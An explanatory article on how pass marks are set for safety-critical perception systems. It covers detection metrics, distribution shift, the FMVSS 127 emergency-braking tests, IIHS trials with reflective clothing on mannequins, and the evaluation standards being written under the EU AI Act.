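# Acceptance criteria for safety-relevant perception systems: in-distribution accuracy and out-of-distribution testing

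## What it means to accept a perception system

A perception system is the part of a machine that interprets sensor data. It takes in camera images, laser or radar echoes, or medical scans and outputs statements that the rest of the machine or a doctor can act on, such as "a person stands eleven metres ahead" or "this mole is probably malignant". Most current perception systems use neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Nobody can tell by inspecting such a network whether it will find a pedestrian in fog, so someone has to test it and decide whether the results are good enough for a machine that can injure people. The system's acceptance criterion is the condition it must meet before it is released or bought.

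### From a wrong output to an injury

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026), for example, examines a car detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each lidar frame is a cloud of measured points, and the detector's network draws a three-dimensional box around every car it recognises. The motion planner, which sets the vehicle's path and speed, acts on these boxes. A box where there is no car can make the vehicle brake or swerve unnecessarily. If a box is missing, the planner may choose a path through a car or, in a pedestrian detector, through a person.

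Neither error necessarily leads to injury. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), provides the usual terms for the steps in between. It covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though no part is broken, for instance because they misread the road. A *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance such as rain, activates a weakness in one component. The component's wrong output then contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, and harm follows if the surroundings permit it and nobody regains control in time. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. This would frighten the passengers on an empty road, but it may injure them if a lorry is close behind.

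A perception error does not always lead to harm. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, imagine a network that encounters an unfamiliar sign ordering vehicles to stop. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also means stop, the vehicle still stops and the error does no damage. Two detectors with the same number of errors can therefore pose quite different risks, so an error count is evidence about risk but does not measure it.

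### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a tester cuts 10,000 short scenes from road recordings, including 100 with a person in the vehicle's path, and records whether the detector reported a person in each one.

| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Nobody present | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |

*Recall* is the share of real persons that the detector found, here 90%. The *miss rate* is the share it did not find, 10%. *Precision* is the share of reports that were true, here 90 out of 140, or 64%. The 50 reports of a person where there was none are *false alarms*, and their rate depends on the denominator. They occurred in 0.5% of the empty scenes but make up 36% of the reports. If a specification requires "false alarms below 1%" without giving the denominator, this detector would pass if the rate is calculated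 over empty scenes but fail if it is calculated over reports.

*Accuracy* in the strict sense is the share of all answers that were right, here 99.4%. Even a detector that never reported anybody would score 99.0%. One that missed 40 people and raised only 5 false alarms would score 99.55%, higher than the detector in the table, although it would miss four times as many people. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an app that claimed to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

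Accuracy gives every error the same weight. One could multiply the misses by some factor, but as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe, choosing that factor means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. Reporting recall and precision separately postpones that judgement but doesn't remove it, because someone must still set a minimum for each.

For object detectors, there is often no total from which to compute accuracy, because empty space does not come in countable pieces. Engineers instead report precision and recall per object. Patel and Jung count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box (the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover) is at least 0.5, so a badly placed box on the right car counts as wrong. A vehicle records many frames as it approaches a pedestrian, and a miss in 10% of frames may mean that the detector loses pedestrians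 briefly or that it never finds one pedestrian in ten. The planner can often compensate for the brief misses. For safety, the natural unit is therefore the *encounter*, one complete event in which the system must detect something. In the phrase "in-distribution accuracy", "accuracy" refers loosely to whatever measure of correctness suits the task.

### From tolerable risk to a number for the detector

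ISO defines an acceptance criterion as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". The criterion may be qualitative, or it may be a number taken from traffic statistics, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres. Unreasonable risk is risk that is unacceptable in the context according to society's moral concepts, so the criterion explicitly rests on a value judgement.

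A *validation target* is the value a developer uses to argue that the system meets the acceptance criterion, such as a stated number of hours of endurance running without hazardous behaviour. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, a 2022 conference paper, describes it as an amount of testing effort, in hours or representative miles. Acceptance criteria and validation targets apply to the whole vehicle. A component needs a *performance target*, such as a limit on how often a sensor reports an object that does not exist. Patel and Jung point out that ISO 21448 uses this term without defining it. Their own target limits the average share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, and they leave the safety argument for the whole vehicle to determine the limit. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based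 Automation Features* (2026) breaks the vehicle-level criterion down into separate validation targets for each class of scenario.

In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of "hazard" and "triggering condition" both depend on the term. They also found that the standard applies "acceptance criterion" sometimes to harm and sometimes to hazardous behaviour. A developer deriving a detector's target has to know which of the two the limit applies to. If only some phantom brakings end in an injury, a limit of one event per 100,000 kilometres is far stricter for brakings than for injuries. Putze and colleagues propose to define hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and a hazard as a potential source of harm, which at least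 keeps the definitions from being circular.

### What an in-distribution test set can estimate

Most scores come from an *in-distribution* (ID) test set, which has the same mix of conditions as the training data. In the simplest method, a random split, the developer collects and labels recordings, sets aside a random part before training, and tests on that part. If the test and training examples are drawn independently from the same source, the error rate on the test examples estimates the error rate on further examples drawn from that source.

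Frames from a moving vehicle are not independent, because successive images are nearly identical. A random split puts some of them in the training set and their neighbours in the test set, which Abrecht and colleagues list as leakage. The remedy is to assign whole recordings or whole places to one side. In the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes, for example, each city belongs to a single split.

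A perception system can score much higher when its test places also appear in its training data, so such a score doesn't show how well the system works in new places. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) studies networks that map the road from sensor data. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, their average score fell by more than 35 points of mean average precision (a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall) when the training and test places no longer overlapped. On the larger Argoverse 2 dataset, it fell by 12 points. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) extends the comparison to planning. SparseDrive, a network that both maps the road and plans a path, had an average collision rate of 0.08% on the original nuScenes split and 0.79% on a geographic split, which separates training and test places. After training on the original split, it predicted the outline of a drop-off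 zone in Singapore before the zone was visible, because the same place occurred in several recordings. A pedestrian detector would probably lose less accuracy, because memory of a place helps most in mapping.

The unit used to split the data determines what the test can estimate. A split by frame estimates performance on more frames from the same drives, which is of little use to the buyer. A split by site estimates performance on new sites of the same sort, which is closer to the buyer's intended use. Neither estimates performance in weather or on objects absent from the collected data. Stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen properties equal in both parts, does not help either, because it makes the test set resemble the training set but does not ensure that either resembles conditions on the street.

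### How conditions of use depart from the test

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of shift based on which probabilities involving the input (*x*) and the right answer (*y*) change.

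In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, but the right answer for a given input, p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, an owner may drive at night with a network trained on daytime images, a camera mounting may work loose and blur the picture, or an importer may sell British drivers a car built for American roads. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night as in daylight, although the pixels are very different.

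In a *label shift*, the classes change in frequency, so p(*y*) differs, but each class looks the same as before. If the detector in the table is used on a road where people are ten times rarer, with 10 in 10,000 scenes, it still finds 90% of them, or 9, and still raises about 50 false alarms. Precision drops from 64% to 15% even though the detector has not changed. Precision, unlike recall, therefore depends on how often people appear in the test set.

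The mix of subgroups within a class can change too. Suppose recall for pedestrians is 95% by day and 70% at night. A test set with nine daytime pedestrians for each one at night gives an overall recall of 92.5%. A night bus that meets as many pedestrians in the dark as in daylight gets 82.5%, so its miss rate is more than double the test set's. The same arithmetic applies to people who use wheelchairs, whom Abrecht and colleagues cite as appearing less often in recordings than walking pedestrians.

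New types of object are a harder case. When electric scooters appeared, many detection datasets had no class for them, and according to Abrecht and colleagues a detector would generally class the rider as a pedestrian, which may mislead a planner that expects walking pace. Hodge and colleagues treat an added class as a form of label shift. However, reweighting old test results can account for a change in how often a class appears, but not for an object that the test set never contained. Hodge and colleagues also describe *concept shift*, in which the inputs stay the same but the definition of the correct answer changes.

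### Unfamiliar and out of bounds

Data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they come from conditions that are absent from the training data or much rarer there. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, described in terms of roads, weather, hours and so on. The training data determine the first boundary and the system's intended use determines the second, so the two may not coincide. In-distribution and OOD data both occur inside the ODD, and both occur outside it.

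| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar from training** | A common speed-limit sign in daylight, for a car built for Europe | A city crossroads, for a highway-only function whose developer also trained on city recordings |
| **Unfamiliar** | A rare European sign with only a few training images | A Chinese sign, for a car built for Europe |

The examples in the lower row come from Hodge and colleagues. The dispute over acceptance is mainly about the rare European sign, because the developer has promised that the car works in that case but has little evidence that it does. More data would help, but an engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that some of the data an ODD calls for are very difficult to collect. Ordinary driving data can also fall outside the training distribution. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution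 Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) classes the driving datasets BDD100K and A2D2 as OOD for the network under test, even though their labels overlapped with those of the training data.

The developer's safety claims don't apply outside the ODD, but the developer still has some duties there, because ISO counts foreseeable misuse, such as switching on a highway function in town, as a potential triggering condition.

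An unfamiliar input also does not necessarily lead to an error. A network may handle a new sign correctly, and it may fail to learn a sign that appeared often enough in its training data. Hodge and colleagues count this failure to learn as OOD with respect to the model. It is more commonly called an ID error, and an ordinary test set has a fair chance of exposing it.

### Coping with the unfamiliar and recognising it

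A system can respond well to an unfamiliar input in two ways. It can still give the correct output, which is *OOD generalisation*, or it can detect that the input is unlike its training data, so that the vehicle slows down or hands over control, which is *OOD detection*. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) presents run-time detection as a safety mechanism alongside better generalisation. The two need different tests. For pedestrians in snow, a generalisation test measures recall in snow, while a detection test measures how many snowy inputs the system flags at a stated rate of false alarms on ordinary inputs. The false-alarm rate is needed because a system that flagged every input would be safe but useless.

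Success at one does not imply success at the other. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, scored more than 500 models on ID accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, OOD detection and two other properties. They found the scores largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to single datasets. The study covered only three tasks, too few to establish a general rule, but its results are reason enough to measure the properties separately. The paper also defines OOD detection as flagging inputs outside the system's *operational domain*, which conflates the limits of that domain with the limits of the training distribution. A monitor that learned only from training data responds to unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they fall within the operational domain. Of the examples in the table above, it might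 well flag the rare European sign, which the car should be able to handle, and miss the city crossroads, where the car should not be driving itself.

Whoever sets the pass mark can use two kinds of evidence: in-distribution (ID) accuracy and out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. An ID score has a clear statistical meaning and covers the conditions that make up most of the training mix, but it is an average, so a very high miss rate in a rare condition barely changes it. An OOD test measures performance in such conditions directly, but the tester chooses them, and a recall of 70% in fog is weak evidence of risk until somebody knows how often the vehicle will meet a pedestrian in fog. Should the pass mark rest on one of these kinds of evidence or on both?

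## Rules and contracts that name a pass mark

US law sets a pass mark for pedestrian detection in new cars. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. In the pedestrian test, a car drives towards a mannequin on a track and fails if it makes contact. The pass mark uses neither an accuracy score nor a set of unfamiliar data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the standard in May 2024, after Congress told the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance levels. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

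The pass mark applies to the whole car. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), its reply to petitions from carmakers, NHTSA explains that the rule leaves the timing and force of braking to the manufacturer. A developer must therefore derive the detector's performance target from the no-contact requirement. From 40 km/h, a car braking at 0.9 g stops in about 7 metres, but at 0.5 g it needs about 12.6. The detector in the car that brakes less hard has to find the pedestrian more than 5 metres earlier to pass the same test.

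### What the track test includes

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a US regulation published online in the eCFR, requires pedestrian braking to work at any speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h, and braking for a vehicle ahead to work at any speed above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h. It also specifies the test-track conditions in some detail.

| | What NHTSA may test | What it leaves out |
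|---|---|---|
| **Light** | Daylight of at least 2,000 lux; darkness of at most 0.2 lux, with low beams and with high beams | Everything between, such as dusk or a road with street lamps; driving towards a low sun |
| **Weather** | 0 to 40 °C, with wind up to 6.7 m/s in pedestrian tests | Rain, snow, fog, smoke, frost |
| **Road** | Dry, even and nearly level | Wet or broken surfaces, hills |
| **Surroundings** | Nothing within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path, apart from objects the test itself calls for | Bridges, overhead signs, ordinary street clutter |
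| **Sensors** | Clean and unobstructed | Dirt or ice on the sensor or windscreen |
| **Pedestrian** | An adult and a child mannequin of fixed design | Wheelchair users, people carrying large objects |

Most of the omissions are everyday conditions. The dark test's 0.2 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) is roughly moonlight, so a pedestrian crossing under a street lamp falls between the day test and the dark test. The requirement that braking must work up to 73 km/h also applies only "under the conditions specified" for testing, so on that wording a car that never brakes for pedestrians in the rain could comply.

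The standard also limits unnecessary braking. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those laid over roadwork trenches, and automatic braking must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. The standard has only two such tests, too few to estimate how often a car would brake unnecessarily in traffic. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports in *NHTSA* (2026) that lorry drivers have complained about false braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass. FMVSS 127 doesn't cover heavy lorries, but its tests wouldn't detect the same fault in a car, because NHTSA never drives the test car under a bridge.

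One requirement that applies beyond the track is that the system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including performance loss from a blocked sensor, and show the driver a warning light if it can no longer meet the standard. This resembles a simple form of OOD detection. It covers mud on the camera, but it would not obviously cover the network's failure to recognise a person when the camera is clean.

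Since the test conditions are public, a developer can rent a track, record the specified mannequins there and add the recordings to its training data. The legal test is then in-distribution for that developer's network. For a network trained only on road traffic, a mannequin moving across an empty track might be quite unlike the training data. A pass can therefore be evidence of performance on inputs either like or unlike the training data, and the regulator cannot tell which from the result alone.

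### Why the number is zero

NHTSA did not derive "no contact" from a tolerable number of deaths, although ISO's definition of an acceptance criterion might suggest that approach. A US vehicle standard has to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms, so the debate over the pass mark has mostly been about what cars can do.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to permit contact at speeds of up to 10 km/h. It pointed out that only one car in the agency's tests of 2023 models had avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and that even this car had hit it on at least one run of the hardest scenario. NHTSA replied that the car cost less than the market average and was not designed to meet the rule. The agency also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars for safety,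 in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of models that avoided it on all runs rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. NHTSA added that it may set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology, even if no car on sale yet meets all of them.

One car that nearly always stops is good evidence that this performance is physically possible at an ordinary price. It is weaker evidence that a manufacturer can promise the same for every car it sells, as the standard requires. NHTSA answered that manufacturers are responsible for differences between cars of one model, as they are under every other vehicle standard. That is a fair legal answer, but it doesn't settle whether manufacturers can build every car to perform this well.

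By late 2026 NHTSA had become less confident that manufacturers could meet its automatic emergency braking rule. Its press release of 24 November, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, announces only a proposed extension, despite the title. The compliance date would move from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that cars still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The proposal keeps the no-contact requirement, but NHTSA asks for data on whether manufacturers can meet it and on the risks of unexpected braking. The 2029 date still stands while the proposal is open for comment.

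Manufacturers certify their own cars under this system and may not sell a car they cannot certify. NHTSA worries in its notice, quoted by Land Line, that the present timetable could therefore keep cars off the market. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaigning group, called the postponement "an unnecessary delay". The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the end of that February, according to National Law Review.

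FMVSS 127 seems to be among the stricter tests of this kind. 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* compares it with UN Regulation 152, an international rule on emergency braking, and with the protocols of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for consumers. According to the overview, the US rule has higher speed thresholds and requires vehicles to avoid contact. 4activeSystems sells test equipment and so has some interest in strict rules, but NHTSA's difficulties with the deadline also suggest that the rule is strict.

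### How many failures to allow

A pass mark also needs a rule for repeated runs. Carmakers asked that a car pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five out of seven runs. They argued that the existing US brake standard allows several attempts at some tests. NHTSA refused, saying that the two kinds of test differ and that cars can meet the requirement without extra attempts.

The choice matters more than it may appear to. Suppose a car has a fixed chance of avoiding the mannequin on each run and the runs are independent. The binomial formula then gives its chance of passing under each rule.

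| Chance of avoiding contact on one run | Passes if 5 of 7 runs succeed | Passes if all 7 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 21% |
| 90% | 97% | 48% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 93% |

A car that hits the mannequin on one run in five would usually pass under the carmakers' rule, while a car that hits it on one run in a hundred would sometimes fail under a rule that allows no failures. The carmakers wanted to allow for a real difficulty, which is that braking varies between runs. According to their association, NHTSA's research on three cars had found that the moment of braking, measured as time left before the collision, varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h a car covers about 1.7 metres in that time, so a manufacturer has to build in a margin to be sure the car stops even when it brakes late.

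The standard also sets no limit on the number of runs. A car that avoids contact 99% of the time has a 93% chance of passing seven runs but only a 37% chance of passing a hundred. How strict "no contact" is therefore depends on how many runs NHTSA chooses to do, and the requirement does not correspond to any particular miss rate. Passing does not show that a car never hits pedestrians, even on the test track.

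### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested how lighting and a pedestrian mannequin's clothing affect braking. Working for IIHS, they drove three small SUVs from the 2023 model year, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. The mannequin crossed from the near side of the road in some trials and from the far side in others.

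Its clothes were black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with three-centimetre-wide reflective strips on the limbs and major joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. The road lighting was 0, 10 or 20 lux, and US highway authorities recommend 20 lux for crosswalks. The experimenters tested every combination of these conditions with low beams and added two conditions with high beams and black clothing, for a total of 26. They ran each condition up to three times per car, but stopped early if the car hardly slowed twice in a row or almost stopped twice in a row.

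The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 trials. The table gives the average speed reduction before contact for some of the conditions, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clothing, unlit road, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black clothing, unlit road, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black clothing, 20 lux, low beams | Slowed | 84% | 100% |
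| Reflective jacket, 20 lux, low beams | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, 20 lux, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| *Share of all trials with a collision* | *84% of 55* | *88% of 59* | *2% of 53* |

The Mazda's result was the clearest. At a crosswalk with the recommended lighting, it lost most of its speed before reaching a mannequin in black, but it did not slow at all when reflective strips were added to the same clothes. The Honda slowed for black or white clothing when the road was lit, but it never slowed for the jacket or the strips. It also did not slow for the black mannequin on the unlit road with low beams, so the reflective material made nothing worse there. The Subaru's only collision was with the mannequin wearing the strips, at 10 lux.

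Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may break up the human figure, so that the software no longer recognises a whole person. They could not inspect the software to check. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people in reflective clothing the training data contained, so the trials don't establish that the clothing was out-of-distribution. The trials show that the results depended strongly on clothing in two cars, with a few trials per condition and at a single speed. The experimenters rightly ran no statistical tests on such a small sample. Road workers usually wear their strips on fluorescent fabric, and that combination might have worked better.

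Later tests by AAA, an American motoring organisation, did include such clothing. Carey, in *AAA*, reports that cars avoided the pedestrian target in 0% of night-time trials in 2019 and 60% in 2025. But the effect of the high-visibility outfit that roadside assistance crews wear varied, so the problem had not disappeared as night-time braking improved.

For the three cars in the clothing trials, a simple fixed test would have picked out the best one. The trials included a mannequin in black on an unlit road with low beams, which resembles the dark test in FMVSS 127. Only the Subaru stopped in that condition, and it was also the only car that handled nearly all the others. IIHS's *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* (2019) rates both the Honda and the Subaru "superior", the top category, and the Mazda "advanced". Those ratings are a less fair comparison because they cover cars from the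 2018 and 2019 model years, and the hardware and software may have changed by 2023.

That may not last, because the Honda and the Mazda both did better with more light. If a manufacturer fitted stronger low beams and tuned the detector until the car reliably stopped for a black-clad mannequin on an unlit road, the car could pass the dark test and still drive into somebody wearing reflective strips. The Mazda behaved much like this when it slowed sharply for black clothing at 20 lux but not at all for the strips. The standard test would then be a less useful guide than it was for cars sold before manufacturers designed for it.

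### Designing for the test

Kidd and Spivey warn that the specifications for standard mannequins "may encourage narrow design" of the detection software. Their trials can't confirm this, because we don't know from them what the developers trained on. The carmakers' trade association provided better evidence in its petition to NHTSA. It argued that the 2023 cars could not show the new rule to be practicable, because manufacturers had designed them only to meet the performance levels in a 2016 voluntary commitment. It also said that manufacturers build margins into their designs to comply with braking standards. By this account, the companies design their cars to meet the test's requirements with a safety margin, and don't aim for more than that.

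Most new cars had emergency braking by the time IIHS introduced a harder test of braking for other vehicles, and the earlier test had been one of the institute's most successful programmes. Yet only one of the first ten small sport utility vehicles to take the harder test earned a good rating, and four were rated poor.

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. Too little night-time testing may contribute, but darkness also makes detection physically harder for a camera. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger, Perez-Rapela and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 trials on 212 vehicles and found that braking came later and took off less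 speed at night with low beams than by day. With high beams the difference largely disappeared. At least part of the night-time weakness therefore comes from a shortage of light, which a manufacturer would have to overcome even without a test for it.

Designing for the test can benefit the public when the test includes a condition in which many people die. The jump from 10% to 56% in the IIHS test at 70 km/h took a single model year, and IIHS says that carmakers are already working on night-time braking because its ratings now emphasise it. Designing for the test does harm when manufacturers neglect other conditions, and when people wrongly believe that a pass covers those conditions too.

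A fixed test also has advantages that a more searching one may lack. Three carmakers can each publish an excellent recall figure from their own data, but nobody can compare the figures because the data differ. When all three cars face the same mannequin, the difference between 2% and 88% is clear. A regulator can also act on the result, because whether the car touched the mannequin is a matter of fact. A manufacturer could more easily dispute a rule that demanded "adequate detection in all foreseeable conditions".

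Specifying a test's conditions makes it enforceable but also makes it easy to prepare for. NHTSA defends FMVSS 127 partly by arguing that it tells manufacturers all the conditions they need to know. The agency calls the test track an idealised environment and says that it cannot efficiently test all the variation of real roads in a vehicle standard. It accounts for some of that variation when estimating how many lives the rule will save, but a car does not have to handle it to pass.

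FMVSS 127 already uses a method that could solve part of this problem. In tests with a stationary vehicle ahead and no braking by the driver, NHTSA may pick any speed from 10 to 80 km/h (eCFR). Manufacturers know the range but not the speed, so they have to build cars that work throughout it. The regulator could treat clothing the same way by publishing a list of garments, including reflective ones, and choosing from it on the day of the test. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations consider varying the clothes, and this seems no less objective than varying the speed. The tests would still cover only the garments that someone had thought to list.

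### Putting a pass mark in a contract

A buyer can require more than the law does. If a port operator is buying a pedestrian detector for its yard vehicles, a contract clause requiring "at least 99% accuracy" would be nearly worthless, because a mostly empty yard inflates that score. Requiring the supplier to state the detector's recall is a little better, because the supplier then makes a specific claim that could be wrong. But the supplier still chooses the test recordings, and the easiest way to report high recall is to choose easy ones.

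To set a real pass mark, the operator has to specify what counts as one encounter, how far away the detector must report the person, and how many misses are allowed in which conditions. It should require tests on wet ground, under floodlights and with the reflective jackets its own staff wear, because a car can pass FMVSS 127 without being tested in any of these conditions. It also has to set a separate limit on false alarms, or the supplier could meet the recall figure with a detector that stops the vehicles every few minutes.

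Unlike NHTSA, the operator can also agree the conditions and limits with the supplier in advance but keep the test recordings to itself, and it can record new ones before it accepts a software update. The supplier can then tune its system only to the agreed conditions, which are the ones the operator cares about. This testing costs money, and a small buyer may have too few staff or encounters for a convincing test. It may also not know whether one miss in a hundred is tolerable in its yard, which is harder to decide than how to write the clause.

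## Standards that leave the pass mark to the developer

European law would not give the port operator a numerical pass mark either. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers many kinds of AI system, from exam grading to tumour detection, and has no equivalent of the no-contact rule in FMVSS 127. Its Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 contains no metrics or acceptability thresholds.

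Lawmakers left this gap on purpose. EU product law normally states the results a product must achieve and leaves the technical details to *harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. For the AI Act, these organisations are CEN and CENELEC. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with it has a *presumption of conformity*. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that the product breaks the law.

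### What the Act means by accuracy

The Commission's request to the standards bodies describes accuracy as a system's capability to perform its intended task, and distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that an assessment of accuracy has to consider the system's purpose and its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The detector in the hypothetical road test, which missed one person in ten, could therefore be inaccurate in the Act's sense despite scoring 99.4%.

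The company that puts the system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, chooses the metrics and the minimum scores. In its technical documentation, the provider must list and justify the metrics and give the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. Article 15 also requires it to state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so a buyer at least has a figure to check against its own recordings. Most providers assess their own compliance, although some products need approval from an outside body. Fines can reach €15 million.

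These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026 through a set of amendments known as the Omnibus. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as biometrics. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation and for the safety components of those products.

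Most safety-relevant perception systems belong to the second group. The Commission's draft guidelines, which Mondaq summarises, treat an AI system as a safety component if its developer intends it to perform a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that tunes a household gas appliance therefore counts as a safety component even if its developer describes it only as a way to save fuel, because a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

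The 2024 Act does not apply Article 15 directly to cars and aircraft, but obliges the EU to take its requirements into account when writing vehicle and aviation rules. A melanoma app would probably have to meet Article 15 itself because it is a medical device, while a car's pedestrian detector would only have to meet whatever version of it the vehicle rules adopt.

### A catalogue of metrics

The most detailed European draft for perception systems so far is prEN 18281, on "evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems", which went out for comment in March 2026. The draft text, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines evaluation methods under 39 headings. The first covers accuracy, precision and recall. Others cover how well a predicted box overlaps the true one, how well a tracker follows the same person from frame to frame, and how closely a network's stated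 confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Another clause matches the methods to tasks such as object detection and depth estimation. It also gives typical ranges of values, but only as information to help readers interpret a score.

The scope of prEN 18281 describes its metrics as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that do not on their own "guarantee stable performance across all deployment contexts or operating conditions". A developer can use them as inputs to a robustness assessment, for example by measuring recall again in fog, but prEN 18281 refers to another standard for robustness. It also does not fix the choice or weighting of metrics, which depend on where the system will work and what an error could cause.

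Some of its provisions would still prevent bad practice. Where one class is much rarer than another, testers must correct for the imbalance, for instance by reporting *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on each class. In the hypothetical road test, the detector that never reports anybody has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The detector that missed 40 people had a higher plain accuracy than the original, but its balanced accuracy is lower, at 80.0% compared with 94.7%.

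This correction works for classes but not for weather or light, so a mostly daytime test set can still hide poor recall at night. The general part of prEN 18281 says that test data "should" represent real operating conditions and have an appropriate balance of conditions. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, and the draft uses "shall" for correcting class imbalance. The draft also has a clause on test resources, including the size and diversity of the data, but it takes up at most one of more than fifty pages.

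One method in the catalogue, the Fréchet Inception Distance, does compare conditions. It measures how different two collections of images are, and according to the draft, testers can apply it to training images and images from operation. The port operator could use it to check whether its floodlit yard looks different from the supplier's training set, but the distance would not measure how many people the detector misses there.

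### The robustness standard that does not exist yet

CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one standard, prEN 18229-2. Work on it began in May 2025, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's project list. The corresponding Serbian entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, says a comment period closed on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency" instead and included no accuracy or robustness part among the major projects.

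Accuracy and robustness then returned as separate projects. DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for both part 4, on accuracy, and part 5, on robustness, and shows no draft of either. The old number, part 2, can mislead anyone looking for them. In November 2026 DIN still listed part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the summary beneath that title describes transparency, so the draft is probably the transparency standard. The reference to robustness in prEN 18281 also still points to part 2.

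The start date leaves 16 months before the first high-risk deadline and two years before the deadline for products. CEN and CENELEC have already missed one deadline. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, the first request, from May 2023, set delivery for April 2025, and a new request in 2025 moved it to August 2026. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from that enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already reported.

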